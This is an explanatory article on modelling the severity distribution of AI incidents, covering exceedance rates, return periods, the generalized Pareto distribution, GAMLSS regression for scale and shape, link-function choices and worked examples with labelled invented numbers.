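# Estimating the tails of AI incident severity with distributional regression

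## What a severity distribution contributes to a risk estimate

A severity distribution is a probability distribution for the size of the harm from a single event. Insurers use one to price policies, and banks use one to decide how much capital to hold against fraud and failed systems. In both fields, most events are small, and a few enormous ones cause much of the damage. Harm from AI systems may well follow the same pattern. If it does, most regression models will be of limited use for estimating catastrophic risk, because they predict average harm, and an average contains little information about the worst cases. Distributional regression methods model how the whole severity distribution varies with recorded features of a system and of the way people use it.

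### Incidents, severity and exposure

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a 2024 OECD policy paper, limits the term to events that caused actual harm and calls a potential danger a hazard. The harms it covers include injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights.

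Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, measured in money, deaths, people affected or an ordered rating. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines it as the magnitude or intensity of the negative impacts and requires only a ranking of severities. The formulas below, however, require units such as dollars or deaths, because a scale whose top rating is "critical" gives a two-million-dollar loss and a two-billion-dollar loss the same rating. A covariate is a recorded feature, such as the sector or the system's degree of autonomy, that may change the severity distribution.

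Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could occur. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) call it "the opportunity for harm to occur" and point out that a raw count of incidents mixes people's readiness to report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of use. For self-driving cars, miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that even with that measure, severe outcomes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. For most other AI systems, usage figures do not exist or are not public.

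The number of AI incidents can rise even as the rate of incidents per use falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the two years. Yet the largest losses seem to have grown. The notable case of 2022 involved a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing over fabricated claims in Google's AI search results, with tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts at stake.

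A few lawsuits are weak evidence about an upper bound, and Trout and colleagues call their own indices noisy and short. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) provides tentative evidence of a similar pattern for self-driving vehicles. Incident counts have levelled off while a severity-weighted series has drifted upwards, though the upward trend is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.078). If both trends are real, incidents are becoming rarer per use but more severe, and a single risk score would not show these changes separately.

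### How often, and how bad

Actuaries keep them apart. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, writes an insurer's expected cost as frequency times severity: the expected number of claims multiplied by the expected amount per claim. With exposure made explicit, the same split for AI reads:

expected yearly harm = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × expected severity

Trout and colleagues base a pricing formula for AI agents on this product. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models catastrophic AI losses with one variable for the occurrence of events and another for the loss from each event.

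The standard version assumes that incidents are independent and that their number has no bearing on their size. These assumptions are doubtful for AI. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the foundation models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could hurt thousands of customers at once. An analyst must then decide whether to record one huge incident or thousands of small ones, which determines whether the harm raises the severity estimate or the frequency estimate.

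Expected severity is also a poor summary when one event can dominate. A Wisconsin property insurance fund that *Loss Data Analytics* uses as a case study had 1,377 claims in 2010, and one of them, at over $12 million, came to nearly half the year's total. For catastrophic risk it is usually more informative to ask how many incidents per year to expect above some stated level. Choose a high severity u, the threshold, and call every incident above it an exceedance. If λ is the yearly rate of exceedances, then for any level x above u:

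yearly number above x = λ × P(severity > x, given severity > u)

The second factor is an exceedance probability, here the chance that an incident with severity above u also exceeds x. Using the same systems more in the same settings raises λ but does not change this probability.

Suppose that 20 incidents a year cost more than $1 million, and that one in 400 of those costs more than $100 million. The expected number above $100 million is then 20 × 1/400 = 0.05 a year. Its reciprocal, 20 years, is the return period, the average wait between such events. If usage doubles and nothing else changes, the return period drops to 10 years.

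A return period is the average time between events, though it is easy to misread as a schedule. *100 year flood*, an explainer by the US Geological Survey, equates a 100-year flood with a 1% chance in any given year, and adds that one rare flood does not make another less likely soon after. In the invented example, if incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one above $100 million is about 4.9% in a given year and 63% over 20 years, so there is a 37% chance that the "20-year" event does not occur in that time.

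### What mean-based regression leaves fixed

Ordinary least squares is the obvious tool for finding out whether severity depends on covariates. It fits the line that minimises the sum of squared gaps between observed and predicted severity, and the line estimates expected severity for given covariates. Because the gaps are squared, one huge loss can shift the line a great deal. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, caution that least squares may be unsuitable when severities have a heavy tail. To get a tail probability from the line, the analyst must also assume a distribution for the scatter around it, usually a normal distribution with the same variance for all covariate values.

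Insurers often prefer to model claim sizes with a gamma generalized linear model. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) attributes the model's popularity to the gamma curve's resemblance to the observed distribution of claim sizes, which are positive and skewed to the right. The model transforms a weighted sum of the covariates, typically with the exponential function, to get expected severity. In the standard version, a single additional parameter sets the shape of the gamma curve for all incidents. So if the model predicts that average harm is three times as high for highly autonomous systems, it also triples the median, the 99th percentile and every other percentile.

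In an exponential distribution, the simplest gamma distribution, the 99.9th percentile is 6.9 times the mean, whatever the covariates. The chance that an incident exceeds 20 times the mean is e^(−20), or about one in 485 million. Both figures come from the assumed curve rather than a history of large incidents, and ordinary incidents largely determine the curve's parameters. This is fine if severities do follow a gamma distribution, because the mean and the form of the curve then determine every tail probability. Otherwise, the model can estimate the average well and still get tail probabilities wrong by many orders of magnitude.

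Both methods are forms of mean-based regression, in which covariates change expected severity and the rest of the distribution keeps its form. *Conditional Transformation Models* (Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann, 2012) observes that many regression models treat everything beyond the mean as fixed, or as a nuisance that must not depend on the covariates. In distributional regression, several features of the distribution can vary with covariates (*Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models*, 2026). Malavasi and colleagues model cyber losses with GAMLSS (generalized additive models for location, scale and shape), which lets each parameter of a chosen distribution vary with covariates.

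### Heavy tails and the generalized Pareto distribution

Here, a distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of exceeding a level falls roughly as a power of that level. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write this as P(X > x) = L(x)/x^α, where α is the tail index and L changes too slowly to matter much. Far into the tail, doubling the level divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2^α, so with a tail index of 1 the probability roughly halves. Under an exponential distribution, doubling the level squares the probability, so if one incident in a thousand exceeds some level, one in a million exceeds twice that level.

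Losses from European floods, storms and extreme temperatures look heavy-tailed. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) analyses 4,055 observations from 1980 to 2023, in which the top 5% of losses account for 64% of the total and the bottom 75% for 7%.

An analyst rarely knows which distribution produced the data, but the tail can be modelled without knowing. The peaks-over-threshold method discards everything below u and studies the excess Y, the amount by which an exceedance passes u. As Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, set out, under mild conditions the distribution of the rescaled excess approaches one particular family as u rises, whatever the distribution below the threshold looks like. The role is similar to that of the normal curve for averages. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution,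 or GPD, and the probability that an excess is larger than y is:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches or shrinks all excesses in proportion. The shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is, and for positive ξ the tail index is 1/ξ. When ξ is 0, P(Y > y) becomes e^(−y/σ), as in the exponential distribution. When ξ is negative, excesses cannot be larger than −σ/ξ. Integrating P(Y > y) over all y gives the mean excess, which is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

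Multiplying the GPD probability by λ gives the yearly number of incidents above u + y. Only ξ varies in the table. The rate stays at the invented 20 exceedances a year over $1 million, and σ is fixed at $2 million.

| Shape ξ | Median excess | Mean excess | Chance that an exceedance passes $101 million | Return period of that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.4 million | $2 million | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 | about 3 × 10^20 years |
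| 0.5 | $1.7 million | $4 million | 1 in 676 | 34 years |
| 1 | $2 million | infinite | 1 in 51 | 2.6 years |

The median is nearly the same in all three rows, so someone looking at typical large incidents would have trouble telling them apart. At ξ = 0.5 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, which makes the usual error bars on an average unreliable. At ξ = 1 the mean is also infinite.

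σ has no meaning apart from its threshold. Belzile and Davison show that if the GPD holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξ(v − u). With ξ = 0.5, raising the threshold in the example from $1 million to $11 million takes σ from $2 million to $7 million and the mean excess from $4 million to $14 million. An incident that has already passed $11 million will, on average, pass it by far more than a typical exceedance passes $1 million. Under the exponential distribution the expected remainder would stay at $2 million however bad things had become.

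All this holds only in the limit as the threshold increases, but any threshold used in practice is finite. Raising the threshold excludes more of the incidents that do not belong to the tail but leaves fewer to fit, so choosing it is itself a problem.

### Infinite means in a finite world

Chen and Wang argue that models with an infinite mean often fit the data better over the range that matters, even though no incident can cost more than all the money there is or kill more people than are alive. In the studies they collect, losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear accidents both have tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 (ξ of 1.4 to 1.7). Six of eight banking business lines had operational losses with a tail index below 1, though only two were significantly below 1. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, describe marine liability claims with ξ between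 0.8 and 1.1, so it is unclear whether their mean is finite.

Every sample has a finite average, but when ξ is 1 or more, that average may not settle as data accumulate, because a new record loss eventually raises it.

Imposing a ceiling makes the mean finite, and sometimes the data support one. Albrecher and Beirlant fit an upper limit to German flood losses after the 15 largest observations bent away from the power law. Where the data show no such bend, the ceiling is a guess, and the mean depends heavily on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ξ is 1.5 and σ is $2 million. If any excess above $1 billion is counted as $1 billion, the mean excess is about $32 million. Raising the ceiling to $1 trillion increases the mean to about $359 million, with no change to any observation. The probability of exceeding $100 million is the same under both ceilings, which is a good reason to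 report exceedance probabilities and return periods when the tail may be this heavy.

### One notation, and the open question

From here on, ξ is the shape and σ is the scale, as in the formula above. Pacifici and colleagues write γ for the shape, and Chen and Wang write β for the scale. Malavasi and colleagues use different parameters, τ = 1/ξ and μ = σ/ξ, so a reported τ of 0.8 with μ of $1 million means ξ = 1.25 and σ = $1.25 million.

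The conversion matters most for regression coefficients. A covariate makes the tail lighter if it raises τ but heavier if it raises ξ. Since σ = μ/τ, a covariate that enters only the equation for τ changes σ as well as ξ.

A covariate can act on the rate of exceedances, on σ or on ξ. Malavasi and colleagues allow all three, while the time-varying model of Pacifici and colleagues lets the frequency of extremes change and holds ξ constant. Doubling the rate halves the return period at every loss level, but raising ξ shortens it more at higher losses. In the invented example, raising ξ from 0.5 to 1 shortens the return period 13-fold at $101 million and about 126-fold at $1 billion. The remaining questions are whether features such as sector or autonomy change σ or ξ for AI incidents, and whether there are enough very large incidents on record to detect such an effect.

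## Fitting a model whose scale and shape depend on covariates

A covariate can change σ or ξ only if that parameter has its own regression equation. *Generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (Rigby and Stasinopoulos, 2005) sets out a general method, GAMLSS, for writing and fitting such equations. The analyst first chooses a distribution for the outcome, which may be strongly skewed or heavy-tailed, and then decides which of its parameters should depend on covariates.

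### One equation for each parameter

Write θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the parameters of the chosen distribution. The equation for parameter number k is:

g_k(θ_k) = β_k + s_k1(x₁) + s_k2(x₂) + …

Here x₁ and x₂ are covariates, β_k is a constant, g_k is the link function, and each s is either a straight-line effect or a smooth curve whose form is estimated from the data. A scale parameter must be positive, but a sum of covariate effects can take any value, so analysts usually set the logarithm of the scale equal to the sum. All incidents follow the same type of distribution with different parameter values, and the basic model treats them as independent given their covariates. Stasinopoulos and Rigby (2007) remark in their software guide, *Generalized Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape (GAMLSS) in R*, that an analyst will seldom need covariates in every equation.

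Letting the standard deviation depend on covariates can change a risk estimate even when the distribution is normal. In *Distributional Regression for Data Analysis*, Klein (2024) models weight-for-height scores for roughly 1,500 children in the Nigerian state of Kano, where a score below −3 means severe malnutrition. One model lets only the mean depend on age and sex, and another lets the standard deviation depend on them too. The second model fits better. Compared with it, the first understates the risk of severe malnutrition for babies under 10 months and overstates it for children over 40 months.

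The GPD has two parameters, so its regression version has two equations. With one covariate x and log links, they are:

log σ(x) = a + bx

log ξ(x) = c + dx

Suppose x is an autonomy rating from 0 to 8 and the threshold is $1 million. At a rating of 0, σ is $2 million and ξ is 0.5, as in the earlier example. These numbers are invented.

Each additional point of autonomy multiplies σ and every percentile of the excess by e^b. If the coefficient b is 0.3 and d is 0, moving from a rating of 0 to 1 raises σ to $2.7 million and the median excess from $1.7 million to $2.2 million. The chance of an excess above $100 million rises from 1 in 676 to 1 in 381, a 1.8-fold increase. The chance of an excess above $1 billion also rises about 1.8-fold, because the factor approaches e^(b/ξ) far out in the tail.

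The coefficient d describes how the covariate changes tail-heaviness: a one-point increase in the covariate multiplies ξ by e^d. If d is 0.2 and b is 0, the same one-point increase raises ξ to 0.61 and leaves the median excess at about $1.7 million. But an excess above $100 million becomes 2.4 times as likely, with a probability of 1 in 285, and an excess above $1 billion becomes 5.3 times as likely.

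The coefficient b depends on the threshold because σ does. If the threshold is $11 million instead of $1 million, the two scales in the example with b = 0.3 become $7 million and $7.7 million. For the same step in autonomy, b is now about 0.1, although the distribution of losses has not changed. The coefficient d stays the same. But when ξ varies with the covariate, the amount that a higher threshold adds to σ also varies, so a covariate that affected only ξ at the lower threshold will appear to affect both parameters at the higher one.

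### From likelihood to fitted curves

The fit looks for the coefficients under which the observed excesses are most probable. For incident i, with excess y_i, the logarithm of the GPD's probability density is:

ℓ_i = −log σ_i − (1 + 1/ξ_i) × log(1 + ξ_i y_i/σ_i)

Adding ℓ_i over all exceedances gives the log-likelihood. A few very large incidents can strongly influence this sum. With σ at $2 million, an excess of $100 million has a density 6.8 times as high under ξ = 1 as under ξ = 0.5. For an excess of $1 million, the density under ξ = 1 is 0.87 times that under ξ = 0.5, so it takes about 14 excesses of this size to cancel the evidence from the $100 million one.

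Smooth terms need a restraint, because a sufficiently flexible curve would bend towards every single incident. GAMLSS therefore maximises a penalised log-likelihood. For a common type of smooth curve, the cubic spline, it has the form:

Σ ℓ_i − ½ Σ_j λ_j ∫ s_j″(x)² dx

The second derivative s_j″ measures how sharply curve j bends, and λ_j sets how heavily that bending is penalised. At λ_j = 0 there is no penalty, while a very large λ_j forces the curve into a straight line. Many analysts instead use P-splines, which build a curve from many short polynomial pieces and penalise differences between the coefficients of neighbouring pieces, as *Combinations of distributional regression algorithms with application in uncertainty estimation* (2024) explains. *Asymptotic theory for extreme value generalized additive models* (Yoshida, 2023) gives σ and ξ separate penalties, so an analyst can make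 the curve for ξ stiffer than the curve for σ.

The simplest fitting method, the RS algorithm, updates one parameter's equation at a time. For the GPD it works like this:

1. Give all incidents the same σ and the same ξ. *A New Generalized Birnbaum-Saunders Regression Model* (2026), which uses the GAMLSS software for a different distribution, likewise starts with every covariate coefficient at zero.
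2. Hold ξ fixed. For each incident, calculate how fast the log-likelihood changes as log σ changes, and how fast that slope itself changes. These two numbers yield a target value for log σ and a weight. A weighted regression of the targets on the covariates gives the new equation for σ. If it contains several smooth terms, update them in turn, fitting each to whatever the others leave unexplained.
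3. Hold the new σ fixed and update the equation for ξ in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the penalised log-likelihood stops improving.

Updating one equation at a time works best when the two parameters can be estimated almost independently. In the GPD they cannot, because a larger σ with a smaller ξ often fits nearly as well. In a large sample without covariates, the correlation between the two estimates is −1/√(2(1 + ξ)), or −0.58 at ξ = 0.5. The alternative CG algorithm accounts for this interaction but can be unstable at the start. In one example, Stasinopoulos and Rigby run RS for ten rounds and then switch to CG. Another remedy is to model σ(1 + ξ) instead of σ, because its estimate is uncorrelated with that of ξ in large samples. Yoshida extends the theory to this version. The coefficients in its first equation describe σ(1 + ξ), so they are not comparable with b.

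The likelihood can have several peaks, so a fit can converge without finding the best solution. The usual check is to refit from different starting values. Stasinopoulos and Rigby rarely found this to be a problem, but suggest this may be because their samples were fairly large. Klein adds that the confidence intervals often contain the true value less frequently than they should. Bayesian fits, which produce a distribution of plausible coefficients, had more accurate intervals in simulations.

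Several R packages can fit these models. *Distributional regression models for Extended Generalized Pareto distributions* (Le Carrer and Gaetan, 2022) lists gamlss, VGAM and evgam as offering GPD regression with smooth terms, and bamlss provides Bayesian fits. Parameter names can be confusing because gamlss labels its parameters mu, sigma, nu and tau regardless of what they mean, and in Le Carrer and Gaetan's extension the shape ξ is called mu.

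### Which data, and how much flexibility

The analyst must first decide whether to model all incidents or only exceedances, the incidents above a high threshold. Modelling all of them uses all the data and doesn't require choosing a threshold. The GAMLSS project offers over 100 distributions for this, according to its website. But ordinary incidents largely determine the fit, as they do in mean-based regression. Le Carrer and Gaetan point out that the gamma distribution, for example, describes most rainfall well but underestimates extreme rainfall because its tail is too light.

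*Tail Halos* (2026) uses a compromise, the extended GPD. The simplest version replaces H(y), the GPD's probability of a value below y, with H(y)^κ. The extra parameter κ reshapes the lower part of the distribution, while ξ still controls the upper tail. The paper lets κ, ξ and the scale all depend on covariates. In principle, the extended GPD removes the need for a threshold. But when Le Carrer and Gaetan fitted hourly rainfall from 274 French weather stations, they dropped everything below 0.5 mm because this improved the fit, especially in the upper tail.

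Fitting a GPD only to exceedances keeps ordinary incidents from distorting the tail estimate, but the analyst must then choose a threshold. Ranjbar, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the Extremes of Seasonal Viruses and Hospital Congestion*, plot the mean excess against the threshold and look for the point beyond which the plot is straight, as the GPD implies. That plot is unreliable if ξ is 1 or more, because the mean excess is then infinite.

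The model can use one ξ for all incidents or let ξ vary with covariates. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which σ depends on covariates and ξ is constant. All exceedances then contribute to a single estimate of ξ, which helps considerably when there are few of them. But a constant ξ is a strong assumption. The ratio of two groups' tail probabilities levels off at high losses if the groups share a ξ, as with the factor of 1.8 above, but grows without limit if their shapes differ. The assumption therefore matters most for losses larger than any on record, where it is hardest to test.

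A straight-line effect uses one coefficient, whereas a smooth curve may use several, and a yes-or-no covariate leaves nothing to smooth. Ranjbar and colleagues had 280 exceedances in their model of the ratio of positive to negative flu tests at a Swiss hospital, and judged straight-line weather effects sufficient. They also gave less weight to observations that fitted the model badly, because irregular testing on days such as New Year's Eve had produced outliers. This is a sensible way to handle recording quirks, but it is risky when estimating catastrophes, because a genuine record loss can also look like an outlier.

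### Comparing models and checking the tail

More flexible models almost always fit the existing data better, so an information criterion charges them for each coefficient. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of coefficients

A lower AIC is better, and each smooth term counts as an effective number of coefficients that depends on the penalty. The Bayesian version, BIC, adds log n per coefficient instead of 2, where n is the number of observations. With 200 exceedances, log n is 5.3, so a separate slope for ξ must improve the fit more to lower the BIC than to lower the AIC. In Klein's malnutrition example, letting the standard deviation vary reduced the AIC from 5,462 to 5,428. These comparisons are valid only between models of the same observations. They can't be used to choose the threshold, because a higher threshold leaves a different set of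 incidents.

Quantile residuals help check whether a model fits well, whereas an information criterion only ranks models against each other. An incident's residual is the point on a standard normal curve that has the same probability below it as the fitted probability of a smaller loss. An incident at its fitted median gets a residual of 0, and one at its fitted 97.5th percentile gets 1.96. If the model is right, the residuals look like draws from a standard normal distribution, even though each incident has its own σ and ξ.

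A worm plot makes departures from normality easier to see by plotting the gap between each residual and the value expected at its rank in a normal sample. The points form a "worm", which should lie flat near zero. A slope indicates the fitted spread is wrong, and an upward curl at the right-hand end indicates the largest incidents are larger than the model predicts. Separate plots for each sector, or each range of a covariate, can reveal errors that cancel out in the full sample.

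These checks are weakest in the far tail, where the catastrophic incidents lie. In a sample of 200 exceedances with σ at $2 million, an excess of $100 million has a residual of 3.0 under ξ = 0.5 and 2.1 under ξ = 1. Neither is alarming, since even under ξ = 0.5 the chance of at least one excess that large among 200 is one in four. Yet the probability that a given excess is that large is 13 times as high under ξ = 1, as in the earlier table. The AIC has a similar weakness because it adds up the fit over all 200 incidents, and only about two of them lie beyond the 99th percentile.

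A larger sample can expose such errors, at least at moderate percentiles. *Distributional Regression Models*, the opening chapter of a 2024 textbook on GAMLSS, models the body mass index of 7,294 Dutch boys by age. Normal, gamma and inverse Gaussian models gave almost indistinguishable curves for the average at each age, but 4.2% of the boys were above the inverse Gaussian model's 97th percentile, rather than the expected 3%. A four-parameter distribution, with every parameter a smooth function of age, fitted much better. Errors further into the tail would be harder to detect even in this sample, because only about seven boys would be above the 99.9th percentile.

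### How the link function can drive the tail

The log link keeps a parameter positive, as σ must be. Using it for ξ is a substantive assumption, because it rules out both a tail with an upper limit and an exactly exponential one. Ranjbar and colleagues instead use log(ξ + 0.5), which allows any ξ above −0.5, the point below which the usual large-sample theory fails. Yoshida models ξ directly, so ξ can take either sign and changes by a fixed amount for each unit of a covariate.

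Growth is the greater concern. Under a log link, ξ grows exponentially with the covariate. And ξ is itself an exponent in the formula for high percentiles. The excess that one exceedance in a thousand surpasses is:

(σ/ξ) × (1000^ξ − 1)

Using the invented autonomy rating with d = 0.2, we can compare the log link with a straight line for ξ that gives the same values at ratings of 0 and 1. Both keep σ at $2 million.

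| Autonomy rating | ξ, log link | 99.9th percentile excess | ξ, straight line | 99.9th percentile excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $122 million | 0.50 | $122 million |
| 1 | 0.61 | $219 million | 0.61 | $219 million |
| 4 | 1.11 | $3.9 billion | 0.94 | $1.4 billion |
| 8 | 2.48 | $22 trillion | 1.39 | $21 billion |

If nearly all recorded incidents had ratings of 0 or 1, the data would provide little basis for choosing between the two columns, and the thousandfold difference at a rating of 8 would come almost entirely from the choice of link function.

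Wiemann, Kneib and Hambuckers (2021), in *Using the Softplus Function to Construct Alternative Link Functions*, propose a way to keep ξ positive without exponential growth. If η is the sum of covariate effects, they set the parameter equal to:

softplus_a(η) = log(1 + e^(aη))/a

For large positive η, this function is almost exactly η, so effects add instead of multiplying. As η becomes more negative, the function approaches zero but never reaches it. The analyst chooses the constant a, which controls how sharply the curve bends. At η = 0 the function equals 0.69 when a is 1 and 0.07 when a is 10. Since ξ is often below 1, a small a leaves much of the relevant range of ξ in the curved part, where the function still behaves somewhat like an exponential.

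They tested the idea on operational losses at the Italian bank UniCredit from January 2004 to June 2014. Banks need the 99.9th percentile of such losses to set their regulatory capital. They took the largest 25% of losses in each of three categories and fitted a GPD whose σ and ξ depended on the previous month's economic conditions, such as interest rates and unemployment. All versions used a log link for σ, and they compared the log link with softplus links at a = 1, 5 and 10 for ξ. The table gives the deviance information criterion (DIC), a Bayesian relative of the AIC for which lower is also better.

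| Loss category | Losses | DIC, log link | DIC, softplus (a = 1) | DIC, no covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 4,034 | 23,593.2 | 23,595.0 | 23,626.2 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 3,302 | 16,532.3 | 16,532.8 | 16,542.7 |
| External fraud | 1,598 | 6,547.1 | 6,545.6 | 6,567.5 |

Covariates improve the fit in every category. The link barely affects the fit but can greatly change the predicted tails. Depending on the category and the value of a, the largest predicted 99.9th percentile was 1.5 to 3,471 times as large with the log link as with softplus. The difference was especially large for external fraud, where the DICs of all four versions were within 1.6 of each other. Wiemann and colleagues call the capital requirements under the log link unrealistic.

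The true percentiles are unknown, so a smaller prediction is not necessarily a better one. The best evidence for softplus here is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which gives extra weight to the extremes of the residuals. By this measure, softplus fitted better for external fraud and for clients, products and business practices, but the log link fitted slightly better for execution, delivery and process management. Softplus also gave much narrower confidence intervals for the highest percentiles, but this is weaker evidence because a curve that grows more slowly produces narrower intervals whether or not it is correct. It is sensible to fit both links and report the range of estimates when they disagree. Choosing between them would be even harder with a few hundred AI incidents than with thousands of bank losses.

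### Why not estimate the high percentiles directly?

Quantile regression doesn't require choosing a distribution, so there is no risk of choosing the wrong one. To estimate the 95th percentile, it fits a line that minimises the weighted sum of absolute gaps between observed and predicted severity, with a weight of 0.95 for gaps above the line and 0.05 for gaps below it. With these weights, about 5% of incidents fall above the line. Repeating this at other percentiles shows how a covariate affects different parts of the distribution.

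Quantile regression has drawbacks. *Distributional Regression Models* explains that separately fitted lines can cross, so that the estimated 95th percentile exceeds the estimated 99th for some covariate values. Without a distribution, there are also no ordinary residuals with which to check the model. The chapter recommends checking quantile regression and GAMLSS against each other, as Wiemann and colleagues did with 3,082 rents in Munich. A normal model with a log link for the standard deviation seemed to overstate the spread of rents for flats above about 100 square metres, while the same model with a softplus link gave percentiles close to those from quantile regression.

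Such a check works only where there are data. Among 500 incidents, on average only half an incident lies above the 99.9th percentile, so the data barely constrain a line fitted there. A quantile regression fit also does not depend on how far above the line an incident is. If the largest loss were $10 billion instead of $100 million, the fitted 95th percentile would not move, as long as the incident was already above the line. This makes the method robust to outliers, but it discards the information that a tail estimate needs most. A GPD uses that information and gives a formula for losses larger than any on record, but it requires assuming that the formula still holds there.

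Quantile regression and GPD regression combine well. *Spatial Extremes on Domains with Physical Barriers* (2026), a study of waves around the Faroe Islands, uses quantile regression to set the threshold at each of 432 locations to the local 95th percentile. It then fits a GPD to the 35,776 exceedances, with σ and ξ both varying by location. For AI incidents, setting a threshold for each sector in this way would stop sectors with generally higher losses from supplying nearly all the exceedances. It would also change what the coefficients mean. About 5% of incidents would exceed the threshold in every sector, so if $10 million losses were more frequent in one sector, the difference might appear in its threshold rather than in σ or ξ. To compare sectors at the same dollar level, the analyst would have to combine the threshold, σ and ξ.

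## How tail estimates change when the mean is the same

Two groups of incidents can have the same average severity but very different chances of a catastrophe. A small example with invented numbers lets us compare the estimates from several regression models to the right answers.

### Two groups with equal means

Suppose a company runs two kinds of AI deployment, A and B. Each has 20 incidents a year that cost more than $1 million, and the excesses over this threshold follow a GPD. A has σ = $0.8 million and ξ = 0.2, while B has σ = $0.4 million and ξ = 0.6. The mean excess, σ/(1 − ξ), is 0.8/0.8 = $1 million for A and 0.4/0.4 = $1 million for B. A correctly fitted model of mean severity therefore shows no difference between them.

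With these parameters, the chance that an excess is larger than y is:

A: (1 + 0.25y)^(−5)

B: (1 + 1.5y)^(−5/3)

| Excess above | Chance, A | Chance, B | Return period, A | Return period, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.6 months | 6 months |
| $10 million | 0.19% | 0.98% | 26 years | 5.1 years |
| $100 million | 8.4 in 100 million | 2.3 in 10,000 | about 594,000 years | about 214 years |

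Group A is more dangerous at moderate losses. Its median excess is $595,000, against $344,000 for B, and an excess above $2 million is a third more likely in A. But the ranking reverses at about $3.2 million. An excess above $10 million is five times as likely in B, and one above $100 million is about 2,800 times as likely. Over 20 years, B has a 9% chance of at least one excess above $100 million, compared with about one in 30,000 for A.

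The curves must cross because the area under each curve of exceedance probabilities equals the mean excess, which is the same for both groups. A's curve is higher at small losses, so B's must be higher at larger ones. Only about 5% of the excesses in either group are larger than the crossing point, so someone who compares typical exceedances will conclude that A is worse.

Although the means are equal, excesses above $10 million account for 2.6% of the expected loss in A and 26% in B. This makes B's average harder to estimate. B's variance is infinite because its ξ is above 0.5, so halving the typical error of the average takes about 5.7 times as many incidents, compared with four times in A. In a real sample the two averages would differ by chance, and B's would usually be too low because most samples contain too few very large losses.

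The groups also differ widely in how much further loss to expect once a bad incident has begun. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) gives the mean further loss beyond an excess of y as (σ + ξy)/(1 − ξ). Each additional $1 million lost raises this mean by $250,000 in A and $1.5 million in B. Once the excess has passed $100 million, the mean further loss is $26 million in A and $151 million in B.

Insurers face this problem when they price cover for losses above a high level. In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, McNeil (1997) called good tail estimates essential for this pricing and fitted GPDs to large Danish fire losses to obtain them. A policy that pays the part of an excess above $100 million has an expected yearly payment of about $44 for A and $705,000 for B. This is the number of incidents per year with an excess above that level times their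 mean further loss. An insurer who priced both policies from the mean would charge the same for each.

The reversal can also occur when the means differ. If B's σ were 0.2 instead of 0.4, its mean excess would be half of A's, but an excess above $100 million would still be almost 900 times as likely in B as in A.

### Three models of the same incidents

We could fit three models to these excesses. The first is a gamma model whose mean depends on the group. The second is a GPD in which σ depends on the group and ξ is shared, and the third is a GPD in which both depend on the group. The table gives the probabilities each model's estimates would converge to with unlimited data, assuming maximum likelihood fitting and equal numbers of incidents from each group. Any errors in the table therefore come from the models' assumptions.

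| Model | Group | Above $2 million | Above $10 million | Above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma model of the mean | A and B | 15% | 0.05% | about 6 in 10^30 |
| GPD, shared shape | A | 15% | 0.96% | 5.8 in 100,000 |
| GPD, shared shape | B | 8.3% | 0.41% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| GPD, shape depends on group | A | 13.2% | 0.19% | 8.4 in 100 million |
| GPD, shape depends on group | B | 9.9% | 0.98% | 2.3 in 10,000 |

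The gamma model estimates both means correctly and assigns both groups the same curve. That curve describes losses around $2 million tolerably well, but it badly underestimates the probability of losses above $100 million for both groups because the gamma tail is too light. The fitted curve also depends on how the analyst estimates its shape. Some software uses the average squared residual instead of maximum likelihood, and because B's losses have infinite variance, that average doesn't converge as the sample grows.

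The shared-shape GPD has a heavy tail, so its probabilities are at least conceivable, but it ranks the groups in the wrong order at both $10 million and $100 million. The fitted ξ is about 0.42, between the two true values, and the fitted σ is about 0.69 for A and 0.45 for B, because A's ordinary exceedances are larger. When two GPDs have the same ξ, the one with the larger σ has the higher exceedance probability at every level, so their curves can't cross. The model therefore estimates that an excess above $100 million is 2.6 times as likely in A as in B. Its estimate is about 700 times the true probability for A and about a tenth of the true probability for B.

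The model also gets the means wrong, at $1.19 million for A and $0.79 million for B. An analyst who switched from a gamma regression to this model would be using a more realistic family of curves but would judge less accurately which deployment to worry about.

With enough data, the third model recovers the true parameters. Its coefficients still need care, because moving from A to B halves σ and triples ξ. Someone who looked only at the equation for σ would take B to be safer. (Whether a realistic number of incidents could tell A from B is another matter.)

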